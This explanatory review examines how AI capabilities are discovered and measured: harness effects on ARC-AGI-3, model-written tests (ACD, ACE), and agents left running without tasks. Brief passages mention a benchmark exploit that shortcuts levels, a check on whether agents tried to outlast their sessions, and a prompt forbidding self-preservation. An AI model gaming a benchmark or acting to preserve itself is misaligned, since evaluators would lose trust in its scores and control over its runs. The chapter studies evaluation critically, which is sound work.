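To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each screen, sends its moves to the game and determines how much of the past it can still see. The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can keep the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's engineers found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh before every move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

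OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the cut-off with a summary of earlier events. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize has since tested Astra both in the Standard harness and in one that uses these features, which it calls the Provider Adapter. "Reasoning effort" in the table is the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

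| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the first row. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also admits that its launch report compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

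The same model played the same games in both columns, so each column shows what the model can do under particular conditions, as Harding and Sharadin would put it, rather than its ability as such. The conditions here differ in memory. The Standard harness tests both whether a model can discover the rules and whether it can write notes good enough to continue from once its earlier reasoning is no longer available. The Provider Adapter removes most of the second task.

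Some harnesses do part of the model's work in a game. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On yet another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness evidently contained strategies, devised by people, that suited some games and not others. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about it but accepts general settings that any customer can use. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises the past, which are settings of this kind. With them Astra solved hidden games of every sort, so the rules it used must have come from its own training and exploration.

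The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because none of them gets special treatment. The Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect for comparing a model with people, since the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but says this was wrong for the strongest models. It now reports scores from both harnesses.

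### Separating the parts of discovery

A system that learns the rules of a world has to choose informative experiments, remember the results and find a way to act on them. The alien worlds and the ARC games test all three at once. Sawyer and colleagues (2025) made two simpler text games that test the first two separately.

In Feature World, some feature of the objects earns a reward, and the model has to find out which by trying them. If a red cube earns a reward, trying a red ball next shows whether the colour or the shape was responsible, whereas trying the same cube again shows nothing. Most language models did well at this, and some came close to the best possible choices. In Alchemy, the model mixes potions and stones under hidden rules that it can work out only by combining the results of many trials. The models did not improve with experience at first, but several began to once Sawyer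 and colleagues prompted them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. These models are now old, but the remedy resembles OpenAI's two settings and points to the same weakness, which is that the models made poor use of earlier experiments even though they could choose a good next one.

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) examines how a system acts when the goal and the laws of nature are both familiar but it has to discover a method for reaching the goal. A simulated robot arm has to build a given structure out of cubes, under an approximation of real physics and with unlimited practice.

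One of the 51 structures is a T, with two cubes side by side on top of a single one. If each cube has sides of length 1, the centre of each upper cube is 0.5 from the middle of the base cube, exactly above the base's edge, so the upper cubes are liable to fall off. Turning the base by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ from the middle, far enough to support both centres. In another task, the arm has to put three cubes in positions where they will stay only if the two spare cubes balance them. The instructions give no positions for the spare cubes, so the system has to discover that it needs them.

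Ghugare and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models solved most of the easy tasks, so they could operate the arm, but they made almost no progress on the harder ones. Each model had only one run. Some tasks also need finer control than picking up a cube and putting it down, so a model could have the right idea and still fail. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the ARC games, and later models have scored more than a hundred times higher, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

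### What the tester has to know

People wrote the rules, tasks and scoring for all these worlds, or at least chose the goals, so the worlds are new only to the system. This limits how strange the rules can be. XOR and off-by-one positions are familiar to programmers and appear many times in a language model's training data, so only their use in AlienCode is new. A high score there is good evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar ideas, but it doesn't show that the system could find a kind of rule nobody has thought of.

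Scoring rules can hide surprising results. *ARC-AGI-3* explains its cap on level scores with the example of a system that finds an exploit and finishes a 20-move level in two moves. The cap is meant to keep such a result from distorting the average, which makes sense for a benchmark, but someone looking for unanticipated abilities would want to see that level first.

ARC Prize did find that Astra had made up a compact notation for its notes during the games, with short codes for objects, positions and planned moves. In a different harness that allowed it to run programs, it wrote a small set of tools for each game, such as one that predicted where the patrols in the maze would go. No task called for either, and the testers learned about both by reading the records, since the score only counts moves.

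## Models that write tests for other models

People had to invent every rule of AlienCode and the ARC games, which is slow and limits the tests to what a few designers think of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune use a language model to write the tests instead. They hope to find the "unknown unknowns" that human test-writers leave out. In their method, ACD, a "scientist" model writes tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can play both roles.

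A control program keeps an archive of tasks, which at first holds only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It then goes through these steps 5,000 times.

1. It shows the scientist one earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of others, and asks for something new.
2. The scientist writes a task family, which is a short Python program with two related tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. The rule can check the answer by code or pass it to a judge, which is another call to the model GPT-4o.
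3. The subject attempts the tasks. The scientist receives the results and can revise the family up to five times, to repair a mistake or change the difficulty.
4. A separate program converts a description of the family into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It uses these to find the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new one and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
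5. If so, the program stores the family and its result. The subject makes five attempts and needs to pass 60% of them.

At the end, a clustering program groups families with similar embeddings, and the scientist writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

### One task from proposal to report

In one run, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. As scientist, it proposed a family of tasks about interpreting origami instructions and rated the difficulty four out of five. One task was to describe a square sheet after folding it along one diagonal, then the other, then in half horizontally and vertically, unfolding it each time. As subject, GPT-4o correctly answered that the sheet was still square, with creases that crossed at the centre and divided it into eight triangles. The automated judge passed the answer, and the family's overall success rate was 100%.

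The clustering program put the family in a group of 34 about step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o then wrote the report and called the answer surprising because it required spatial reasoning.

GPT-4o may have needed little reasoning to answer. The same part of the report contains its instructions for folding a paper crane, which begin with the same four folds. Many traditional origami models start this way, so GPT-4o had probably read descriptions of these folds. A tester could ask about an unusual series of folds to see whether it can work out the result. However, the loop has no step for checking whether a surprising success repeats on new tasks, and its request for novel tasks steers the scientist away from tasks like the one it has just tried.

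### What the runs produced

Lu and colleagues tried three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each family that passed the novelty filter. The clusters include puzzles, code, legal texts, recipes, jokes and musical notation. Near the end of the run, GPT-4o's filter still accepted about a fifth of new proposals.

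Some of the failures were on surprisingly simple tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, couldn't rotate a three-by-three grid of digits, and on a logic puzzle it kept switching between two houses until it reached the length limit. GPT-4o did fill in a magic square and solve a version of "Einstein's riddle", which involves working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for judging the method.

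Lu and colleagues picked the published examples by hand, so people rather than the scientist model decided what counted as a discovery. They had asked crowdworkers which results were surprising, but the workers chose about 37% of them, too many to be useful. They also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes picked trivial successes or missed failures that surprised the researchers.

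Several of the chosen examples don't hold up well. Lu and colleagues write that they couldn't find their 17-clue riddle online. But the version they print in full has 15 clues and matches, almost word for word, a puzzle that *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o could have answered it from memory.

In another success, GPT-4o described a solid from its front, side and top views. No solid fits these views, because the front view shows a triangle three units high on top of a square with sides of four, for a total height of seven, but the height in the side view is five. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a pyramid three units high with a total height of five, which is also impossible.

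One of the failures is also debatable. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged. Most people would have expected "Cat", but the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so under a strictly literal reading there was nothing to replace.

A stranger problem in the run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist is that some answers attributed to GPT-4o don't match the tasks. GPT-4o supposedly used dog, cat and fish when asked for a cipher made of colour words. It wrote about the invented language Ithkuil when asked for a sentence in Lojban, a different invented language. It described the speech of the Chromavores when asked to design a language for creatures called Resonants. Lu and colleagues count the first answer as a failure to follow instructions and the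 other two as successes.

Each family contains two tasks, and each of the three answers would fit a second task of the same kind. The most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues printed one task's instructions above the other task's answer. If so, the cipher failure may never have happened. Only four examples from this run appear in full, and three have this mismatch.

### Whose map it is

Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run three times at a smaller scale, with 500 proposals each, and got a similar spread of tasks. They conclude that the method can produce a stable "capability signature" for a model.

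But the map may be stable because of the scientist's habits rather than the subject's abilities. When Llama3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the subject, the scientist still produced the same broad categories of task, although the two subjects differ greatly in ability. When Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with the same subject, the number of clusters nearly doubled and the topics changed. The choice of clusters therefore seems to depend mainly on the scientist, although the success rates within each cluster do depend on the subject.

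Sonnet's proposals show how strong such habits can be. Nine of its 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, narrative and linguistics. These nine contain 633 families, or 22% of the total. GPT-4o's novelty filter accepted the families because they combined topics in new ways, though the model being tested may use much the same skill to write about all of them.

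The filter could hardly have detected the repetition, because the embedding covers only the family's name, description, difficulty, an example of its instructions and whether the subject succeeded. The curiosity-driven search for gene networks recorded where each run ended, whereas this search looks for variety in the questions. If a subject answered an ordinary question in a new way, the filter would treat the task as ordinary and might discard it.

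Such a method therefore removes only some of its builder's assumptions. Lu and colleagues no longer choose the tasks, but their prompt asks for single-turn text tasks that a short program or a judge can mark as pass or fail, and the settings limit each response to 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words. The tests can't reveal an ability that needs tools, images or an hour of work. Within those limits, the scientist model can propose only tasks it can describe, and it learned to describe tasks largely from human writing.

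When Sonnet served as a second scientist, it covered most of the regions that GPT-4o had found on the map of embeddings and added others, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. The gain would probably be smaller between two models trained on similar data, and using more scientists cannot reveal the regions that all of them miss.

### Who marks the answers

To check the automated scores, Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of language models 25 cents per task to rate the tasks GPT-4o had written for itself and its answers to them. Their chart of ratings by difficulty adds up to 1,366 tasks, so each family seems to have had about one rater. The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and rejected or weren't sure about the rest. The table compares their verdicts on the answers with the automated ones.

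| | Rater: correct | Rater: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score: pass | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Automated score: fail | 6.4% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues report good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two shares, namely how many of the passed answers were correct and how many of the correct answers passed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 72.2}{2 \times 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4} \approx 0.86.$$

The F1 formula leaves out the bottom right cell of the table, so it gives no credit for catching a wrong answer. A program that passed every answer would score 0.88 here. The automated scores and the raters agreed on 77% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both passed most answers.

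The automated scoring passed 79% of the answers that raters considered wrong. The raters also accepted 59% of the answers that it had failed, so by their standard, most of the failures listed in the archive are not real failures. In one case, GPT-4o correctly gave 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of $2x^2+3x-5=0$, but the judge failed it. Lu and colleagues say such mistakes can come from how the program reads the answer.

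Some of the 17% may be the raters' own mistakes, since they had at most two minutes per task, which is hardly enough to check a proof or a contract. They judged far fewer answers correct on tasks they rated as harder, while the automated success rate barely changed with difficulty. The judge may miss errors in difficult work, or the raters may have distrusted answers they couldn't follow.

GPT-4o marked its own answers in this run, so it may have missed errors it was inclined to make. The success rates are consistent with this. GPT-4o passed only 55% of the families on advanced mathematics and 70% of the puzzles, where an answer is usually right or wrong, but 100% of those on legal texts, dialogue, metaphors and recipes. It may have been better at the second group of tasks, or the judge may have been lenient where no single answer was correct. To find out whether a judge shares the subject's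 errors, a tester would need human ratings for several subject models. If GPT-4o accepted its own wrong answers more often than equally bad ones from an unrelated model, shared errors would be the likely reason. Lu and colleagues collected human ratings only for the run in which GPT-4o tested itself.

For some tasks, code can replace the judge. In one family of tasks, Llama3-8B had to solve a four-by-four Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The puzzle had a 2 at the end of its second row, but the model's solution had a 3 there. A few lines of code can detect this error without containing the solution. With such a checker, a scientist could recognise that a subject had solved a puzzle too hard for the scientist itself. But the scientist still has to write the checker correctly, and code can't check many interesting abilities, such as explaining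 a joke.

### Choosing the most informative test

ACD's search does not work out which test would be most useful next. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) introduces a method that does, called Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE). ACE's prompts resemble ACD's and also ask for tasks that might reveal surprising abilities or failures, but its search stays within one subject, such as mathematics.

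The scientist model, here OpenAI's o4-mini, first divides the subject into broad areas and each area into capabilities, such as factoring polynomials or Bayesian inference. It writes and solves tasks for each capability, then checks the solutions in a separate step and discards doubtful ones. An embedding model converts each capability's name, area and description into a vector, and a further step reduces the vectors to two dimensions.

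ACE then predicts a model's score at every point on the map from the capabilities already tested. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, on the assumption that nearby points have similar scores. A common version sets the correlation between two points at distance $d$ to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the distance over which scores stay similar. If the tester has measured one capability exactly, the share of the original variance (a measure of uncertainty) that remains at distance $d$ is $1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. That is 22% at half of $\ell$, 63% at $\ell$ and 98% at twice $\ell$. A single test therefore gives a good estimate for close neighbours and almost none for distant capabilities.

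The researchers compared two rules for choosing the next test. One picks the capability with the most uncertain score, even if it is far from most of the others. The other picks the test that would most reduce the average uncertainty over the remaining capabilities. They tried both on the model o3-mini with 78 mathematical capabilities, reserving half to check the predictions. The two rules lowered the prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

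In a larger experiment, ACE generated 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks. The researchers report that it came within 0.01 of exhaustive evaluation, measured by root mean squared error, after testing fewer than half of the capabilities. This could mean that the predicted scores were typically off by one percentage point, or that testing the remaining capabilities would have improved the predictions by only one point. The second reading is a weaker claim, but it seems more likely because scores on related capabilities can differ by dozens of points. In either case, ACE reduces only how many tasks the subject model has to run, since the scientist model still has to write and check all of them first.

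The way ACE reduces the number of tests makes it less suitable for finding surprises. Its uncertainty formula uses the locations of the tested capabilities, not their scores, so an odd result doesn't lead to more tests nearby, except indirectly if the program re-estimates $\ell$. To find what a model is best at, the ACE paper suggests a different rule that favours points with high predicted scores as well as high uncertainty. A search for unexpected abilities might instead test near the results that differed most from their predictions.

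ACE also chooses from a fixed list. The researchers would like to reverse the embedding, so that a point in an empty part of the map becomes a description of a new capability, but they leave this for later work. As evidence of good coverage, they note that the list includes 94% of the mathematical skills defined on Wikipedia. That is a sensible check for a general evaluation, but a skill already described on Wikipedia is unlikely to be one that nobody anticipated.

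*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when results on some tasks can guarantee anything about the rest, which ACE's predictions leave open. For a model that has to perform in several environments, the paper shows that the number of tests needed depends on how far the environments differ, by a particular statistical measure. It doesn't propose a new way to generate tests, but its result means that a tester using a search like ACE's needs evidence about how the untested capabilities relate to the tested ones, and similar descriptions may not be enough.

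### Faulty tasks and independent checks

ACE's researchers solved 180 mathematical tasks by hand to test its automatic check. The check had accepted 159 solutions, only one of which was wrong. It had rejected the other seven wrong solutions, but also 14 correct ones. This makes it much more reliable than ACD's scoring, though the comparison isn't quite fair, since mathematics problems usually have definite answers and ACD's judge also had to assess stories and jokes.

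The 180 tasks came from 12 capabilities. Elsewhere, some scores look suspicious, as in these examples from the set of 78.

| Capability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric polynomials | 90% | 96% | 83% | 1% | 48% |
| Chinese remainder problems | 65% | 86% | 39% | 95% | 3% |
| Stirling numbers | 2% | 17% | 4% | 11% | 1% |
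| Proof by induction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

o1-mini was the best of the five at Chinese remainder problems, so it is hard to believe that it could do almost nothing with symmetric polynomials. It may have put its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Stirling numbers count the ways to divide a set into groups, and the tasks may have been very hard, or their answers may have been wrong. All five models also had perfect scores on proof by contradiction, natural deduction and the formalisation of statements in logic. Either the tasks were too easy, or the judge passed anything that looked like a proof. The researchers present fine-grained differences between models as an advantage of ACE, but a fault in a task or its scoring can produce differences that look just the same.

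They recognise that a scientist model may have systematic biases and suggest using a panel of different models to write and check tasks. They also mention statistical methods, such as the Dawid–Skene model, that estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. A majority vote is wrong in only about 10% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 20% if they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, their perfect agreement also makes them look reliable. A panel therefore helps most when its models come from different developers and it also includes checks written in code or a person who knows the field. Another remedy is to use tests that don't require a known correct answer, such as the one that looked for contradictions between an agent's statements about where things were.

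None of these checks would reveal an ability that the task description leaves out, because both methods fix what is measured before the subject answers. If a model invented a useful notation to solve a Sudoku, as GPT-6 Astra did for the ARC games, the archive would record only that the Sudoku was solved. Lu and colleagues published their complete evaluation logs, however, so someone could still search the answers for behaviour that the scoring rules did not cover.

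## Agents observed without an assigned task

Even when a model writes the tests, the model being tested still gets a task. A few researchers instead give a language model a memory and some tools but no task. They prompt it to continue whenever it stops, then read the record of what it did. The memory lets the model continue work it began in an earlier session.

An agent observed without an assigned task shows what it tends to do, but someone still wrote its prompt and chose its tools, so it may have more direction than "no task" suggests. *GenericAgent* (2026), for example, describes an agent that starts work once its user has been away for half an hour. Nobody tells it what to do then, but it picks its jobs from routines that its builders had already given it.

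### Szeider's eighteen runs

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a closing note to itself, which became the input for the next cycle. It could save, search and delete entries in a memory, and message a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start conversations. It couldn't run programs. The prompt stated that the model had no external task and could do what it wanted.

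Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent set itself a project and worked through it, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it theorised about its own nature.

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
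| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent spent its ten cycles designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. It applied the puzzle to itself and went on to theories of consciousness.

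A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It wrote that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its notes about itself. Its only specific prediction had failed, but the agent described its behaviour as consistent with its nature. It then predicted only that it would start the following cycle with some kind of internal reflection, which was much harder to get wrong because that category covers every use of its memory.

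### Other explanations for the patterns

The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. It also explained that the agent existed in cycles, kept a database of memories and had an operator. It described little else, so an agent that followed the instruction had little to explore except itself. This may be why the agents in 11 of the 18 runs examined themselves. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the sentence about exploration in some runs and, in others, adding something unrelated to look at, such as a folder of old weather records. The prompt can't explain why the models differed, though, because they all received the same one.

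The operator's replies differed between runs, and some clearly influenced the agents. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. It then chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples. In the Opus run, the operator objected to a far-fetched link with Gödel's theorems, and the agent then turned to scientific theories. Later it asked what would count as winning their game, and the operator answered that the game wasn't infinite, "since I'm mortal". The agent ended by reflecting on how finitude creates meaning.

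All seven projects came from the three models that wrote to the operator least often, and the three that wrote most often built none. Conversation with a person may encourage a model to talk about itself, or models that talk about themselves may have more to ask. To find out which, a tester could answer every message with the same neutral sentence or remove the message tool.

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Szeider lists values between 0 and 0.2, where a model nearly always picks the likeliest continuation, so three runs from the same prompt may agree because so little is left to chance. The evidence for this is mixed. Grok 4 showed all three patterns at a temperature of 0. According to Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, GPT-5 has a fixed temperature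 of 1, in which case Szeider's setting of 0 had no effect on it. The obvious control is to repeat all the runs at a higher temperature.

Three runs per model is also a very small sample. A model that builds projects only half the time would do so in all three runs one time in eight, so Szeider's description of some models as deterministic goes too far. The difference between models is better supported. Randomly assigning the 18 labels would give OpenAI's two models the project label in all six of their runs only about once in 2,650 tries. Twenty or thirty runs per model would give a usable estimate of how often each one builds something.

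That calculation depends on the labels being correct, but Szeider defined the three patterns after seeing the runs, and some runs could belong to more than one. A Grok agent that built a simulation of emotions counts as a project-builder, although Szeider notes its philosophical undertones. A Gemini agent that turned its insights into a "Generative Hypertext Engine" counts as a theorist. A researcher could test the scheme by fixing the definitions, collecting new runs, hiding the models' names and having several people label each run independently. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents go about everyday tasks, collects three records for each model and task and annotates each record three times.

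Using a single language model as the labeller would be risky, because models can judge the same histories very differently. Szeider asked all six models to rate all 18 histories for signs of conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 10, as if each history were the model's own. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet's averaged 6.9. Szeider doesn't treat the ratings as evidence of consciousness, and this disagreement would make them poor evidence.

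Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more abilities or tried to outlast its session. But a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten has about a 15% chance of not appearing in any of the 18 runs, and the agents could only write notes and messages, so they had no obvious way to outlast their sessions.

### What models write about, build and learn

Kwon and Zou (2026) collected far more data on a simpler question in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave 16 open models 36 short openings with no topic, in six styles, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark, and let each model continue for up to 4,096 tokens. Each model produced 16,000 texts at a temperature of 1, for a total of 256,000. One of the 16, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the texts by topic, including its own, but the main findings held when Kwon and Zou tried other labellers.

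Topics differed across the four model families. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Together, those two topics made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with fewer than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Large and small models of the same family mostly wrote about similar topics, so the 16 models are closer to four independent cases.

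GPT-OSS's preference for technical subjects fits with the projects that GPT-5 and o3 built for Szeider, but these are different models, and a resemblance between two studies proves little. The setup also matters, because Kwon and Zou had removed the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. With the template in place, models often replied to the same openings by asking what the user wanted. Both responses are real tendencies, and neither is a better guide to what the model is "really" like.

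The topics a model writes about most don't show what it is good at either. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of the four families, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Someone who judged its abilities by what it wrote unprompted would probably not think to test it on law.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool built an agent that sets its own tasks. It used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could run code and read and write files. The harness prompted it to propose a task before each run, so it could not choose to go without one. Over several runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the training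 data.

The agent examined the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. It also repeated tasks it had not recorded as finished. Telling it to store each task with the action and the outcome produced the most varied choices, so some of its apparent narrowness of interest came from poor record-keeping. The results are descriptive, without counts, and larger models may well do better.

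Molinaro and colleagues allowed less of this freedom so that they could collect quantitative data. They compared five models, each run 50 times, with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions, tried a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learned whether it worked. Nobody told the players which potions to choose or that a test on all six would follow.

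| | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it. A player who knows only one of the six recipes scores about 17% in the test, which matches GPT-5's median. Its low score therefore reflects its choice of potions more than its ability to learn the other recipes. A tester would have to ask it to learn all six to measure that ability.

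In each of its 50 runs, Claude chose the first potion on the list more often than any other. The researchers had shuffled the potions between versions of the game, so the model was favouring a position rather than a particular potion. A tester who always listed them in the same order might have reported that Claude had a favourite potion.

They also tried several controls that Szeider's study lacks. Setting the temperature to 0 raised how often Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose the same potion again from 35% to 99%, but Claude hardly changed. When they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success during free choice rose from 7% to 45%. Models still differed from people overall when asked to reason step by step or to answer as human participants. Gemini came closest, but its performance varied less between runs than human performance did between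 individuals.

### Twelve weeks on the open internet

Later studies have let agents run for much longer. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) left six agents running for about twelve weeks with access to online services and a budget they were meant to replenish by earning money. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemma model. One composed over a thousand pieces of music. Another collected its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for five dollars. None earned enough to cover its costs, so the researchers gave each an allowance of 15 dollars a day.

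At first the agents mostly reacted to messages, but later most of the messages they sent counted as spontaneous. Spontaneous activity climbed steeply after Masumori and colleagues rewrote the prompt in late April. The old prompt described a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The new one described artificial life "living in the real world". The researchers concede that they can't separate the effect of the new prompt from the agents' own development. They could have tested this by running two copies of each agent at the same time, one with each prompt.

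The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, so a reply sent after 20 minutes would also count. As the chat gets quieter, a larger share of messages will pass this test. Total activity fell after the researchers introduced the allowance in May, which may have helped keep the spontaneous share high.

People also helped the agents by creating accounts for them, repairing failures and adding tools they had requested, and information about the project sometimes reached the agents. Masumori and colleagues regard such involvement as part of their method, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a long-lived agent needs. But this involvement makes the record much harder to use as evidence of what the models do by themselves.

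### An algorithm that never ran

Szeider's ant-colony agent shows that an agent without an assigned task can look impressive without demonstrating the ability it appears to have. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have long used simulated scent trails to search for short paths. The agent proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes. Over the following cycles it wrote out the procedure, analysed a model with two paths, linked the idea to a technique from reinforcement learning, planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote a Python script for it.

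The agent had no tool to run the script, so it reasoned through the code instead and predicted that the new method would fail much less often than the usual one. It found four bugs and ended the run with a plan to fix them.

This is good evidence that o3 tended to turn free time into a technical project, at least under Szeider's prompt. It also shows that o3 could keep a long design document on one subject. It is not evidence that o3 could invent a better search algorithm. Testing that would require repairing the script and running it many times against the usual method on the same grids. It would also require a literature search, because other people had proposed repellent trails years earlier and the idea may have come from the training data.

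A more modest result can be better evidence if people can check it. Anyone can run the leap-year checker that Nachkov and colleagues' agent wrote on the years 1900 and 2000 and see whether its answers are right. Kwon and Zou noticed that some models began repeating links to personal pages. Most of the links led nowhere, but when they checked one Llama text in January 2026, its Facebook and Instagram links both worked. This is fairly good evidence that the model can reproduce real people's details.

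### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, went furthest in checking what free-running agents had learned. They placed 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position of every object as text and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Each had 30 hours and no assigned goal. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

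The agents built towers, spelled names in cubes and rolled the rock at rows of "pins". One drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and never climbed onto a platform. A file in the workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored, so the variety didn't come only from the model. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter prompt. Szeider's prompt needs the same kind of control.

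They argue that much of this behaviour meets the usual criteria for play. They then gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island. This comparison is more useful than the question of whether "play" is the right word.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
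| Put objects on the highest point, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard produces more cubes, an effect the designers had hidden for agents to find. A gap as large as 8 versus 2 would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

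The two groups used the same model, so any lasting difference had to come from the notes. The researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes and ran the agent five more times on each goal. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its other three scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. Without that note, it built taller towers. The researchers edited the notes of only three agents, but the effects were specific enough to show that the agents were using their notes.

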